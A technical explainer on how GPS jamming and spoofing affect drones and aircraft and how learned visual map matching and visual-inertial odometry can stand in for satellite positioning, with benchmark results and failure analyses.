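# Robustness of Learned Visual Navigation under GPS Jamming and Environmental Change

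## How satellite jamming affects a vehicle, and what cameras can replace

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), the best known of which is the American GPS, transmit radio signals that a receiver uses to calculate its position. Most drones carry a receiver, as do ships, cars and airliners. Because the signals are faint, anyone with a suitable transmitter can overpower them with noise (jamming) or imitate them so that the receiver reports a false position (spoofing). Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both have become common well outside the war zone.

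A vehicle without usable satellite signals can still estimate its position from cameras, motion sensors and a stored map. Neural networks now do part of this work, but a network that performs well on pictures like those in its training data may perform badly on others. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. A typical example is a network that was trained on pictures of fields only in summer and is then used when the fields are covered in snow.

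### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite broadcasts a known code, along with data about its own orbit and clock. The receiver generates a copy of the code, shifts it in time until it lines up with the incoming one, and so measures how long the signal took to arrive. Multiplied by the speed of light, that delay gives a distance. The receiver's clock is cheap, however, and an error of one microsecond lengthens or shortens every distance by 300 metres. The clock error therefore enters the calculation as a fourth unknown beside the three coordinates. For a satellite *i* at the known position $s_i$, the measured distance is

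$$\rho_i = \lVert s_i - x \rVert + c\,b + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $x$ is the receiver's position, $b$ its clock error, $c$ the speed of light and $\varepsilon_i$ whatever noise and atmospheric delay remain. Four satellites give four equations. With more than four, the receiver computes the $x$ and $b$ that fit all the measurements best.

Satellite navigation signals are vulnerable to jamming because they are very weak when they reach the receiver. They travel more than 20,000 kilometres and can arrive at −160 decibel-watts, a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt, according to *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026). This is below the receiver's own thermal noise, so the receiver can recover the signal only because its code is known. A jammer can be simpler, and according to the survey, one watt can disrupt reception within 30 kilometres.

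By a rough calculation, a one-watt jamming signal sent from 30 kilometres away with a clear line of sight arrives some 2,500 times stronger than the satellite signal. But 30 kilometres is probably the outer limit of disruption rather than the distance within which every receiver fails completely. In one test that Zeng and colleagues cite, an older receiver still found a valid position 16% of the time when the jamming was about three million times stronger than the satellite signal. By the same calculation, a one-watt transmitter would have to be less than a kilometre away to jam that strongly.

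### What the vehicle does next

When jamming stops the receiver from providing a position, the autopilot switches to its built-in fallback. DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight* (2026), a trade guide that draws on manufacturers' documentation, describes the usual fallbacks. A DJI drone with neither satellite positioning nor a working vision system stays level but cannot brake or hover in place, so it drifts with the wind. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, lands the aircraft by default, but it can also coast on its inertial sensor, realistically for 10 to 30 seconds. PX4, another open-source autopilot, either descends or terminates the flight, depending on a setting that many pilots never check. The return-to-home button is little help because it needs a position to work.

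Many of these drones already have a downward camera that can hold them over one spot without satellite signals, but it can't determine their position on a map. DJI's enterprise manuals give the camera's working range as 0.5 to 30 metres above textured ground, in at least 15 lux of light. It fails over water, snow or plain pavement.

Spoofing sets off none of these reactions if the attacker is careful. According to Zeng and colleagues, a counterfeit signal just 2 decibels stronger than the real one, about 1.6 times the power, can be enough to capture the receiver. A crude attacker overpowers the receiver until it loses the true signals and locks onto the false ones. A subtler attacker aligns the counterfeit with the true signal and then slowly raises its power, so the receiver never loses lock.

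The autopilot then steers the drone off course as it tries to correct the false position. Suppose the false signals place the drone 100 metres east of its true position. The autopilot steers 100 metres west to return to its route, and the operator's screen shows the drone on course. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used this method to make two drones collide at a chosen point. In another experiment, on a road vehicle, false signals tuned to the navigation software's error checks produced an offset of 157 metres within 100 seconds.

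Airline crews often notice spoofing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), lists sudden clock changes, conflicting readings from navigation systems and false terrain warnings among the symptoms. A small drone has fewer instruments to cross-check and no crew on board to notice a discrepancy.

### How common interference is

The broadest figures come from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. Its head of operations, Nick Careen, reports in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world* that GPS signal-loss events have risen 60% since 2023. The figure is based on Flight Data eXchange, which Rediff's *GPS Interference* describes as a pooled database of anonymised flight data, so it counts losses recorded by the aircraft, whether or not a pilot reported them.

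IATA (2026), using data from the same programme, reports a smaller increase in the rate per 1,000 flights, about 43% between 2023 and 2025, nearly all of it in 2024. The two figures can both be correct because Careen's is a count of events, which grows with air traffic even if the rate stays the same. Careen's comparison also has no stated end date, so it may run into 2026.

Reports of GPS interference are much rarer than recorded losses of GPS. IATA (2025) collected 36,253 reports between January 2023 and September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights, while the recordings show 40 to 56 losses per 1,000 flights in those years. Treating figures from the two databases as one trend would therefore show a fiftyfold change that never happened. Reports of spoofing rose 193% from 2023 to 2025 and reports of jamming rose 67%, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to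 civil aviation*.

Latvia's state air navigation company, LGS, publishes a count of GPS interference cases in Latvian airspace, which LETA reported in *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%* (2026).

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights, worldwide recordings (IATA) | Cases in Latvian airspace (LETA) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 | – |
| 2022 | 30.9 | 26 |
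| 2023 | 39.9 | 342 |
| 2024 | 56.1 | 820 |
| 2025 | 57.1 (provisional) | 1,276 |
| 2026, January–October | – | 848 |

The Latvian count for the first ten months of 2026 is 27.7% lower than for the same months of 2025, and the October count fell from 113 cases to 53. Jamming may have declined, but part of the drop may reflect less reporting if the cases come from crews' reports, as such counts commonly do. EASA guidance lets airlines leave jamming unreported where it had no effect on safety, because the number of reports had become a burden.

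EASA's own monitoring avoids that problem. Aircraft broadcast a quality grade with their position, from 0 (uncertain by more than 20 nautical miles) to 11 (within 7.5 metres). EASA treats grade 7 as the border between good and bad and computes the share of a day's aircraft whose grade went from good to bad during the flight. By that measure, Riga's airspace was still listed among the mainly affected regions on 25 November 2026.

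Counts of disrupted flights are far higher than counts of cases. Sweden and five neighbouring countries reported nearly 123,000 disrupted flights in the first four months of 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. In April, disrupted flights made up more than 27% of the region's traffic.

The same caution applies to the GPS disturbance around Stockholm on 21 and 22 November 2026. *I Sverige registrerede man store mængder GPS-jamming i weekenden* (Andersen, 2026) reports, citing the flight-tracking service Flightradar24, that 40 to 50% of flights to and from Arlanda, the city's main airport, had disturbed GPS. Sweden's Transport Agency called the episode serious and said it was probably the first it had observed on such a scale over several days. But Luftfartsverket, the country's air navigation provider, located the disturbance in Finnish airspace around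 the Åland islands and had no problems over Arlanda itself.

Both accounts can be true, since an aircraft that loses its signal over Åland on the way to Arlanda would still count as an Arlanda flight. EASA's list for that week includes the Helsinki region but not Sweden's. This fits Luftfartsverket's account, although a weekly average over such a large region could easily hide a bad weekend.

The source of the GPS disruption is unknown. InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026) reports that the Swedish agency saw no sign of a natural cause such as a solar storm and declined to blame a state without proof. According to Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026), an analyst suspects a ship that had switched off its tracker.

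Sources can differ on how many aircraft lost GPS in the same incident. *140 flyg tappade GPS över Nordsjön* (Wallenrud, 2026) reports that about 140 airliners lost GPS for 19 minutes over the North Sea on 9 November. HEXBIRD's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (2026) puts the number at about 80 for the same 19 minutes. The public map GPSJAM stayed green that day.

None of these figures applies directly to small drones. An airliner at cruising height has a line of sight to jammers at sea level up to about 370 kilometres away, while for a drone at 100 metres the limit is about 36 kilometres. The drone is therefore not exposed to much of the distant interference counted in these statistics, but the interference that does reach it is stronger because it comes from nearby.

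### The jobs of a visual system

A satellite receiver supplies position, velocity and exact time. Cameras cannot supply the time. Zeng and colleagues regard visual and inertial methods as short-term support, and GNSS as the only viable source of precise absolute position over long periods. How far that holds depends on what the camera is used for.

One job a camera can take over is tracking motion. Visual-inertial odometry follows points in the image from frame to frame and combines their movement with the accelerations and rotations measured by an inertial sensor. It needs no map, and it estimates the vehicle's pose (its position and orientation) relative to the starting point. Each motion estimate has a small error, and as the estimates are added together, these errors accumulate into a position error called drift.

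Most of odometry is still geometry and mechanics, because the laws of projection determine how points shift across an image when a camera moves. Designers who use a neural network commonly give it the first step, such as choosing which points to follow or estimating how they move between frames. Some research systems learn the whole motion estimate, but this is less common.

Odometry accumulates drift, which map matching tries to correct. It compares what the vehicle senses with a georeferenced map to find the vehicle's position on Earth. One or more matches give an absolute fix, which removes the accumulated drift.

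Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS* traces the matching of camera images to a map back to a scene-matching device on Tomahawk cruise missiles in 1986, and describes modern systems as running the same fundamental algorithm on ordinary hardware. This understates the change in many current systems, where one network reduces each image to a descriptor, a short list of numbers that can be compared quickly with those of thousands of map images, and a second network pairs up details between the camera view and the best candidates. The software then uses geometry to calculate the pose from the paired points and discards pairs that do not fit. The learned steps are the ones that distribution shift degrades. The Belfer Center paper names cloud and changes of light or season as the conditions in which visual matching fails. Matching terrain shape by radar or laser works through cloud but does poorly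 over flat ground.

The remaining job is to avoid obstacles. Satellite navigation never did this itself, but it made the job easier, because a drone with an accurate position can fly a route that someone has checked in advance to be above every mast and treetop. A drone that is 50 metres off that route has lost this protection. The mix of learned and conventional methods varies more for this job than for the others. A pair of cameras gives distances by triangulation, and a conventional planner can then search for a clear path. A network can also estimate distance from a single image, or go straight from images to steering commands without computing explicit geometry in between.

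### Four kinds of failure

A system built from these parts can fail in four ways, and a published success rate is of little use unless the reader knows which of them it covers.

The mildest failure is a lost position, where the system has no estimate good enough to continue on and its output shows this. In a simulated flight under full cloud in the Belfer Center paper, the vehicle found no fix on 3 of 44 legs and had to rely on inertial sensing. The paper's median error of 21 metres for this run covers only the legs where the position was reset, so it excludes those three.

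A false fix, in which the system accepts a wrong absolute position as correct, is worse. It affects the autopilot in the same way as spoofing but requires no attacker, since two similar road junctions can cause it.

Collision is a separate kind of failure, because a drone can know its position to the centimetre and still hit an unmapped wire. Another kind is an incomplete mission, where the vehicle turns back, lands early or runs out of battery. This can be the correct outcome, but a drone that lands at the slightest doubt will deliver very few parcels, even though it will have few false fixes and collisions. These failures overlap, since a false fix may end in a collision and a lost position often ends the mission.

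Average error, which navigation papers most often report first, can hide rare but large errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 map matches. In 990 of them the error is 2 metres, and in the other 10 the system picks the wrong junction, 500 metres away. The mean error is about 7 metres and the median is 2, which both look excellent. But at this rate, a drone that takes a fix every ten seconds would get three or four false fixes an hour on average, each of which could send it half a kilometre off course.

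## Finding a position by matching the camera view to a map

To find its absolute position, a drone has to locate its camera image within a much larger map. Ye, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization*, give the example of a 9-square-kilometre map and a camera image that covers 0.04 square kilometres, less than half a percent of the map. When they matched images directly against the whole map, only 34.3% gave a position within 5 metres of the true one.

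Most systems therefore search in two stages. They use descriptors to shortlist a few map tiles (retrieval), then match details only within those tiles. With a shortlist of five tiles, the share of images located to within 5 metres rose to 62.2%. Matching details on every tile added only 1.8 percentage points and took 10.2 seconds per image instead of 0.8.

### Correcting the image and retrieving a tile

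Before the flight, software cuts the map into tiles of equal size and a network computes a descriptor for each. In flight, the software first makes the camera image resemble a tile. It rotates the image so that north is up, using the heading from the drone's sensors, and rescales it so that one pixel covers as much ground as a pixel on the map. At the centre of the image, a pixel covers

$$r = \frac{h}{\sin\theta}\cdot\tan\frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{w^2+v^2}}$$

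metres of ground, where $h$ is the altitude, $\theta$ the camera's pitch below the horizontal, $\alpha$ its diagonal field of view, and $w$ and $v$ the image's width and height in pixels. Take a camera at 100 metres with an 84-degree field of view and 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. Looking straight down, each pixel covers 3.6 centimetres. At a pitch of 30 degrees it covers 7.2. To match a satellite map with 20-centimetre pixels, the software has to shrink the first image about 5.5 times and the second about 2.8 times.

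Rough angles are enough for this step. When Ye and colleagues (2025) added random errors to the heading, errors with a standard deviation of 10 degrees reduced 5-metre accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and those with a standard deviation of 60 degrees reduced it by 25.7 points.

Rotating and scaling the image does not correct for camera tilt. In *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) assume that the camera always points straight down, so that the centre of the image is the drone's position. If the camera is tilted by 10 degrees at an altitude of 100 metres, this position is wrong by about 18 metres.

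Another option is to stretch the image as if the ground were a flat sheet, which works for fields but distorts buildings. *DiffusionUavLoc* (Liu, Ren and Chen, 2025) instead reconstructs a cloud of 3D points from several drone images and draws it as seen from above. The system's first choice of tile was right for 94.1% of drone images with the point cloud and 85.3% with the flat-sheet correction. The reconstruction can fail over water and other surfaces with little texture, in which case the system uses the flat-sheet correction.

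The network now reduces the corrected image to a descriptor $f$, and the software compares it with the descriptor $g_i$ of each tile, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s_i = \frac{f\cdot g_i}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert}.$$

Retrieval ranks the tile with the highest $s_i$ first. Some tile always has the highest score, so retrieval returns one even when the drone has flown off the map.

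### How a descriptor network learns

The standard textbook method is triplet loss. Each training example consists of a drone image (the anchor), a map tile of the same place (the positive) and a tile of some other place (the negative). If $d$ is the distance between two descriptors, the loss is

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; d(\text{anchor},\text{positive}) - d(\text{anchor},\text{negative}) + \text{margin}\bigr).$$

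Suppose the margin is 0.3, the positive is at distance 0.5 and the negative at 0.6. The correct tile is closer, but only by 0.1, so the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.2. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss. If the distances become 0.4 and 0.75, the sum is −0.05, so the loss is zero and this triplet no longer changes the weights.

A negative that looks nothing like the anchor has no effect from the start. At a distance of 1.3, it gives 0.5 − 1.3 + 0.3, which is below zero. Much of the skill in training is therefore finding hard negatives, such as another campus with the same red roofs.

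Many recent systems use a contrastive loss that compares more images at once. *S3Geo* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains on batches of 32 pairs, so each drone image has one right tile and up to 31 wrong ones, called negatives. The loss falls as the right tile's share of the total similarity grows. Ye and colleagues (2025) compared a dozen retrieval networks and concluded that better training and better choice of negatives had improved accuracy more than new network designs had.

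Whatever the loss, the network learns to ignore only the differences that occur between anchors and positives in its training data, so it is vulnerable to distribution shift.

### Lookalikes on a large map

Perceptual aliasing, in which different places look alike to the system, gets worse as the map grows. Suppose a drone has to search 100 square kilometres with no prior estimate of its position or heading. Dividing the area into 10-metre cells gives a million possible positions, and considering 36 headings at each, ten degrees apart, gives 36 million hypotheses. Even if the system accepts only one in 100,000 false hypotheses, a single image leaves about 360 wrong candidates and at most a few correct ones.

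A rough position estimate greatly reduces this number. If motion tracking puts the drone within 200 metres of a known point, and the compass narrows the heading to three of the 36 options, about 3,800 hypotheses remain. The same error rate leaves an average of 0.04 wrong candidates per image, or about one every 27 images.

But both calculations assume that every wrong position is equally likely to pass, and places that look alike tend to be near each other. On an estate of identical terraced houses, the next street is a far more likely mistake than a random cell, and knowing the position to within 200 metres does not rule it out. Combining several images in sequence can help, because the images seldom keep matching a wrong street through a turn.

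### From a tile to a pose

A second network compares each tile on the shortlist with the camera image to find points that appear in both. Sparse matchers pick out distinctive points in each image, such as the corner of a roof or the end of a road marking, and pair them up. Dense matchers skip this selection step and estimate where each part of one image lies in the other.

In tests by Ye and colleagues (2025), the best dense matcher located 73.9% of images to within 5 metres and took 659 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card. The best sparse combination reached 62.9% in 105 milliseconds. SIFT, a hand-designed method that predates deep learning, reached 52.5%. ORB, another hand-designed method, reached 5.4%. It is commonly used to track motion between successive video frames, which look nearly the same, unlike a drone image and a map tile.

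Each matched point on the tile has known east and north coordinates, and an elevation model supplies its height. The software thus has a set of ground points $X_k$ with known coordinates and the pixels $p_k$ where the camera saw them. It looks for the rotation $R$ and translation $t$ that minimise

$$\sum_k \bigl\lVert p_k - \pi(K,R,t,X_k)\bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $\pi$ calculates the pixel at which a ground point would appear and $K$ describes the lens. In other words, it looks for the pose from which the known points would appear closest to where the camera saw them. This is the Perspective-n-Point problem. Three points leave up to four possible poses, and a fourth usually settles which one is right.

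Because the errors are squared, a few wrong pairs can shift the estimated pose far from the true one. Software therefore rejects these outliers with RANSAC (random sample consensus), which draws a few pairs at random, calculates a pose from them and counts how many of the other pairs agree to within a few pixels. After many draws, it keeps the pose that the most pairs agree with and usually refines it using only those pairs, called inliers.

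The number of draws needed rises steeply as the share of correct pairs falls. If half the pairs are right, one in 16 random draws of four pairs contains no wrong pair. If a fifth are right, it is one in 625, and if a tenth are right, one in 10,000. *DECO* (Ye, Teng and colleagues, 2026) allows at most 2,000 draws, which would produce at least one draw with no wrong pair 96% of the time if a fifth of the pairs are right, and 18% of the time if a tenth are. In its four urban test scenes, the average share of inliers was between 13 and 25%.

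The software repeats this for every tile on the shortlist and picks the one with the most inliers. This usually corrects a bad first choice in retrieval, but matching against a wrong tile does not always fail obviously. In one example from Ye and colleagues (2025), the two best-ranked tiles gave positions 1.4 and 2.1 metres off, while the third, which barely overlapped the camera view, gave a position 649 metres off.

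A pose with more inliers can still be wrong, because RANSAC measures only how well the matches agree with each other. On a row of identical houses, every match can be shifted by one house and still agree with the rest. Some systems run separate tests to catch a bad pose.

*OrthoLoC* (Dhaouadi, Marin and colleagues, 2025) also corrects for tilt at this stage. It uses the first set of matches to warp the map tile towards the camera's slanted view, then matches again and keeps the new pose only if the points fit better. This raised the share of images located within 1 metre and 1 degree from 44.4% to 54.6% for one matcher. The best matcher had less room to improve and went from 74.1% to 75.4%.

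### Retrieval scores on University-1652 and SUES-200

Retrieval papers report Recall@1, the share of queries for which the first-ranked image shows the right place. Two common tests for drones are University-1652 and SUES-200. According to *BGG* (2026), University-1652 has 54 drone views and one satellite image of each of 1,652 university buildings. The drone views come from Google Earth's 3D models, at simulated altitudes of about 120 to 256 metres. SUES-200 covers 200 sites, with 50 drone images of each site at each of four altitudes.

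The table gives Recall@1 for a drone image looking for its satellite tile, with Sample4Geo, a widely used network from 2023, for comparison.

| Test | Altitude | Mo and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Sample4Geo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University-1652 | 120–256 m | 96.19% | 94.10% | 92.65% |
| SUES-200 | 150 m | 99.23% | 92.90% | 92.60% |
| SUES-200 | 300 m | 100% | 93.55% | 99.18% |
| SUES-200, trained only on University-1652 | 150 m | 91.65% | – | 70.05% |
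| SUES-200, trained only on University-1652 | 300 m | 99.23% | – | 90.03% |

University-1652 has 41,135 query images, mostly drone views, and 951 satellite tiles to match them against. On SUES-200, scores for matching satellite tiles to drone images mostly move in steps of 1.25 points. This implies 80 test sites, and so about 4,000 drone images per altitude.

Liu and colleagues also report 98.14% on University-1652, but for the reverse task of finding a drone view of a building from its satellite image. Any of the building's 54 drone views counts as correct. To find its own position, a drone has to match its view to a satellite image.

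Even if the 98% figure is accurate, it does not measure how often navigation would succeed. The closed gallery always contains the right tile, and its tiles show separate buildings, whereas a navigation map is continuous and may not include the place at all. A correct tile also gives only a rough position, since the University-1652 tiles are about 118 metres wide. *ReLATE* (2026) adds that most evaluations on these benchmarks assume clean images. Because the rate is per image, a 2% error rate at one fix every ten seconds would mean about seven wrong tiles an hour.

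*SatFix* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well retrieval networks could find a drone's position in metres. It used the drone views from University-1652 and gave each location a continuous, square satellite map 630 metres wide. The networks had to choose among 3,025 overlapping tiles. After retraining on this task, Sample4Geo placed 2.78% of 45,306 test images within 50 metres of their true positions. About 2% of random guesses inside the square would be that close.

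Part of this collapse occurs because University-1652 tests whether a method can identify the building in the camera's view, while the new test requires it to locate the camera. A drone 150 metres up with its camera angled down at 45 degrees views a building 150 metres away horizontally, so even a perfect match of that building would miss the drone's position by that much. The new test therefore shows that Sample4Geo's 92.65% is a poor guide to position error, not that the method is useless.

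Zeng, Shi and colleagues built the test to present their own network, which calculates the position directly instead of choosing a tile. The network does far better, placing 52.08% of images within 50 metres and 17.34% within 10, but a third of its positions are still more than 100 metres off. When they doubled the width of the map without retraining, the share within 50 metres fell to 1.55%, and retraining raised it to only 15.79%. More lookalikes may explain some of the drop, but the larger map was also blurrier because the network shrinks every map to the same number of pixels.

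### Metre-level results on AnyVisLoc and OrthoLoC

Ye and colleagues' (2025) AnyVisLoc dataset comes closer to real use. It contains 18,000 real drone images from 25 areas in 15 Chinese cities, taken at 30 to 300 metres with the camera pitched between 20 and 90 degrees below the horizontal. CAMP, the best retrieval network in their comparison, has a Recall@1 of 94.46% on University-1652. When trained on University-1652, it reached 62.4% on a subset of AnyVisLoc. These figures exaggerate the decline, because a tile next to the right one counts as wrong even though it often overlaps enough for the next step to succeed.

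Retrieval, matching and pose calculation together located 74.1% of all images within 5 metres of their true positions and 94.2% within 20, leaving about 1,040 images more than 20 metres off. The map for this test came from a drone survey of the same area, with an elevation value roughly every metre. With ordinary satellite images and a 30-metre elevation grid, only 18.5% of images were located within 5 metres and 58.5% within 20. A grid that coarse can give a house and its garden the same height. The satellite images were also older and less sharp, so the elevation grid is not the only cause of the lower accuracy.

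This difference matters for a drone under jamming because the better figure requires a prior survey of the area. Such a survey is feasible for a fixed delivery route, but rarely for a search after an earthquake.

Dhaouadi and colleagues' OrthoLoC dataset has 16,425 real images from Germany and the United States. It tests only the second stage, since every image comes with the right piece of map. Ye and colleagues (2026) also test only this stage, on four urban scenes from AnyVisLoc, using the true pose to cut out the map and turn it to the right heading. The table shows how many images produced a close enough estimate, with failed attempts in the 2026 tests counted as misses.

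| Test | Images | Altitude | Pitched less than 60° | Within 1 m | Within 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyVisLoc scene 1 | 300 | 144–303 m | 83% | 79.3% | 99.7% |
| AnyVisLoc scene 2 | 256 | 87–214 m | 100% | 35.5% | 58.6% |
| AnyVisLoc scene 3 | 252 | 92–120 m | 19% | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| AnyVisLoc scene 4 | 1,684 | 116–363 m | 71% | 44.3% | 91.8% |
| OrthoLoC, map from the same survey | 10,923 | 23–201 m | 11% | 55.7% | 64.5% |
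| OrthoLoC, map from outside sources | 5,504 | 23–201 m | 13% | 32.6% | 53.0% |

All six rows use the same sparse matcher. With a slower dense matcher, Dhaouadi and colleagues located 75.4% of images to within 1 metre and 1 degree, and 88.4% to within 5 metres and 5 degrees, on their test sets of 1,591 images taken at 72 to 147 metres. More than one image in ten therefore missed even the looser threshold, although the system had the right piece of map. A drone would have to find that piece first, and any retrieval failures would add to these matching failures.

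### Why low flight and slanting views are harder

A map made from above shows roofs and ground but hardly any walls. A low, slanting camera captures many walls, and a point detector readily picks out their windows and balconies, but these points have no true counterpart on the map.

Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by removing such points. Their method uses a depth network to estimate which way each surface faces, and favours points on level surfaces. In scene 2, where the camera points less than 30 degrees below horizontal in nine images out of ten, the method raised the share of images located to within 3 metres from 48.4% to 58.6%. On OrthoLoC, where most cameras point nearly straight down, the gain was half a percentage point. The larger gain where walls fill the view is good evidence that walls are part of the problem, though scene 2 remained the hardest of the four for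 3-metre accuracy.

Buildings also hide the ground behind them. At a pitch of 30 degrees, a 15-metre house hides 26 metres of street and garden that the map shows in full. Tree crowns also hide paths and kerbs, and from the side a crown doesn't look much like the round blob on the map.

Low altitude adds another distortion, even when the camera points straight down. If the same house is 30 metres to one side of the drone, its roof appears 1.6 metres further out than on a flat map when seen from 300 metres up, and 13 metres further out from 50 metres. At 30 metres, the image also covers only a hundredth of the ground it covers at 300 metres, and may show only a lawn.

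SUES-200 allows a cleaner comparison because it shows the same sites from each of four altitudes. Sample4Geo, trained only on University-1652, found the right tile for 90.0% of images at 300 metres, 80.7% at 200 and 70.1% at 150. But the system of Liu and colleagues, which redraws the scene from above before matching, stays between 92.9 and 93.9% at all four altitudes. Even 150 metres is high for many drones, since the ordinary limit in Europe for flights without special permission is 120 metres.

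In *UAV Visual Localization in GNSS-Denied Environments*, Wang, Tsou and colleagues (2026) matched images from drone flights at 100 to 250 metres over dense buildings, tall vegetation and bare ground to satellite photographs with an elevation model. They report metre-level accuracy overall and reliable matches over built-up areas from moderate and high altitudes, but matching was difficult at lower altitudes and over ground with little texture.

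## Tracking motion and correcting it with map matches

A drone needs to track its motion between map matches, and over woods or bare fields the next good match may be minutes away. Visual-inertial odometry estimates this motion and narrows the search for the next match.

### What the camera and the inertial sensor contribute

The inertial sensor works without light or a view of the ground, and often takes 200 readings a second. Software adds up the measured rotations to get the drone's orientation, then uses the orientation to subtract gravity from the measured accelerations. It adds up the remaining acceleration over time to get velocity, and adds up the velocity to get position.

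But the readings are always slightly wrong. Guo, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LBDU-VIO*, use the standard model

$$\tilde a = a + b + n,$$

where $\tilde a$ is the measured acceleration, $a$ the true one, $b$ a slowly changing bias and $n$ random noise. A constant bias produces a position error of $\tfrac12 b t^2$ after $t$ seconds. With a bias of 0.02 metres per second squared, about a five-hundredth of gravity, the error is 1 metre after 10 seconds, 36 metres after a minute and 900 metres after five minutes.

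The camera limits this error. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* describes how this worked on Ingenuity, the small helicopter that flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024. Its camera photographed the ground 30 times a second. For each picture, the software predicted where stones and sand ripples from earlier pictures should appear, found where they did appear, and used the differences to correct its estimates of position, velocity and orientation. Many systems also correct their estimate of the inertial sensor's bias, so navigation by that sensor is more accurate if the camera then fails for a few seconds.

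Small patches with contrast in two directions, such as a stone or the corner of a road marking, are good features to track. A straight kerb is less useful because patches look the same all along it. The tracker searches for each patch near its predicted position and picks new patches as old ones leave the image.

A single camera cannot measure distance. Flying at 10 metres per second 100 metres above flat ground produces the same images as flying at 5 metres per second at a height of 50 metres. The inertial sensor can supply the missing scale, but Zhang and Lu (2026) point out in *When Do Learned Priors Help Visual–Inertial Estimation?* that this works only if the vehicle's motion is informative enough. On a long, straight flight at constant speed, the accelerometer measures little besides gravity and its own bias. An altimeter helps, and *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed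 with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow* (2025) lists one among the sensors that Ingenuity's navigation filter combined.

### How drift grows with distance

Even if odometry has an error of only 1% of the distance travelled, the drone is 100 metres from its estimated position after 10 kilometres, which is far enough to be over the wrong street.

The percentage does not indicate how the error arises. Suppose the software misjudges every 100-metre stretch by 1 metre in a random direction. Many of these errors cancel, and after 100 stretches the total is typically about 10 metres. If the software instead underestimates every stretch by 1%, the errors add up to 100 metres. A constant heading error of one degree puts the drone 175 metres to the side over the same 10 kilometres.

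Some systems use loop closure, which removes drift when the vehicle returns to a place it has already seen. This works well for a cleaning robot, but *Edge-Enabled VIO with Long-Tracked Features for High-Accuracy Low-Altitude IoT Navigation* (2025) notes that such returns are rare on long outdoor routes. A delivery drone on its way out, for example, may not pass the same place twice.

### What makes odometry fail

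Blur removes the detail that the tracker needs. If a drone flies at 15 metres per second with a camera that covers 3.6 centimetres of ground per pixel from 100 metres up, the ground moves by two pixels in the image during an exposure of 1/200 of a second. From 20 metres up, it moves by ten. Rotor vibration adds noise to the inertial sensor's readings. This noise changes with the drone's motion, but conventional filters assume a fixed noise level.

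Over water, the tracker may find plenty of points, but waves and reflections move on their own, and the tracker attributes their motion to the drone. Bare ground and snow offer too few points. In *Not Losing Your Way* (D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a drone created its own points by dropping markers on the floor or marking walls when tracking became weak. This reduced position error by about 35% in corridor tests with five runs per configuration. In 900 simulated runs, the position estimate diverged less often when the drone flew slowly.

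Flying higher also makes a drone's direction of travel harder to estimate from pictures. If the drone moves 10 metres between two pictures, a point directly below shifts by 5.7 degrees from a height of 100 metres but by only 0.6 degrees from 1,000 metres. When the shift is that small, a slight error in locating the point causes a large error in the estimated direction. Rotation remains measurable because turning the camera shifts near and distant points alike. *ROVO* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates only the camera's rotation. At higher altitude or with a narrower field of view, its rotation error was 20 to 69% lower than the next-best method's, but a drone still needs another source for its position.

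Ingenuity's last flight, on 18 January 2024, shows what can happen when a navigation system has too few surface features to track. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began its descent 19 seconds into the flight. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting.

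Later photographs indicate that the navigation errors led to a high sideways speed at touchdown. In the most likely scenario, the helicopter hit the slope of a sand ripple and tipped so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped. The investigators had no witnesses or flight recorder and consider other scenarios possible. SpaceNews reported that chief pilot Håvard Grip gave the root cause as "visually bland terrain, possibly in combination with high local slopes".

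JPL designed the tracker for flat, pebbly ground, and it was more than sufficient for the five flights originally planned. Flight 72 took place over steep, nearly featureless sand. The tracker was hand-designed software, so a change in conditions can cause a system to fail even if it has no neural network.

Even clear images can cause errors in the filter if their timestamps are wrong. On Ingenuity's sixth flight, in May 2021, the system lost one image and then attached the wrong time to every later one. The software therefore kept correcting errors that did not exist, and the helicopter swung by more than 20 degrees. It landed safely about 5 metres from its target, partly because the software did not use the camera during the final descent.

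### What learned odometry changes

Recent learned systems mostly slow the drift. Guo and colleagues trained one network to predict how the inertial sensor's bias changes and another to predict its noise, and built both into a conventional filter. They tested the system on five recordings, removing 10 seconds of camera images from each. Over the full recordings, the error averaged 14.0 centimetres per metre of path, against 18.7 for the best comparison system. The training and test recordings came from the same sensor platform in the same two indoor settings, so the result does not show how well the networks would work with another sensor or in a windy field.

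A network can also estimate motion without a camera. *Extended Model-Based Learned Inertial Odometry* (Kuruppu Arachchige and Kämäräinen, 2026) uses rotor thrust and gyroscope readings to estimate how far a drone has moved in the last half second. The earlier method it builds on had an average error of 0.93 metres on flight patterns from its training data, but 17.7 metres on one pattern that was new to it. The extended version reduced the average error on new patterns by 28%, but its average error on familiar patterns was higher than the earlier method's, at 1.38 metres. Distribution shift evidently affects inertial data as well as images, even though inertial sensors don't depend on how the scene looks.

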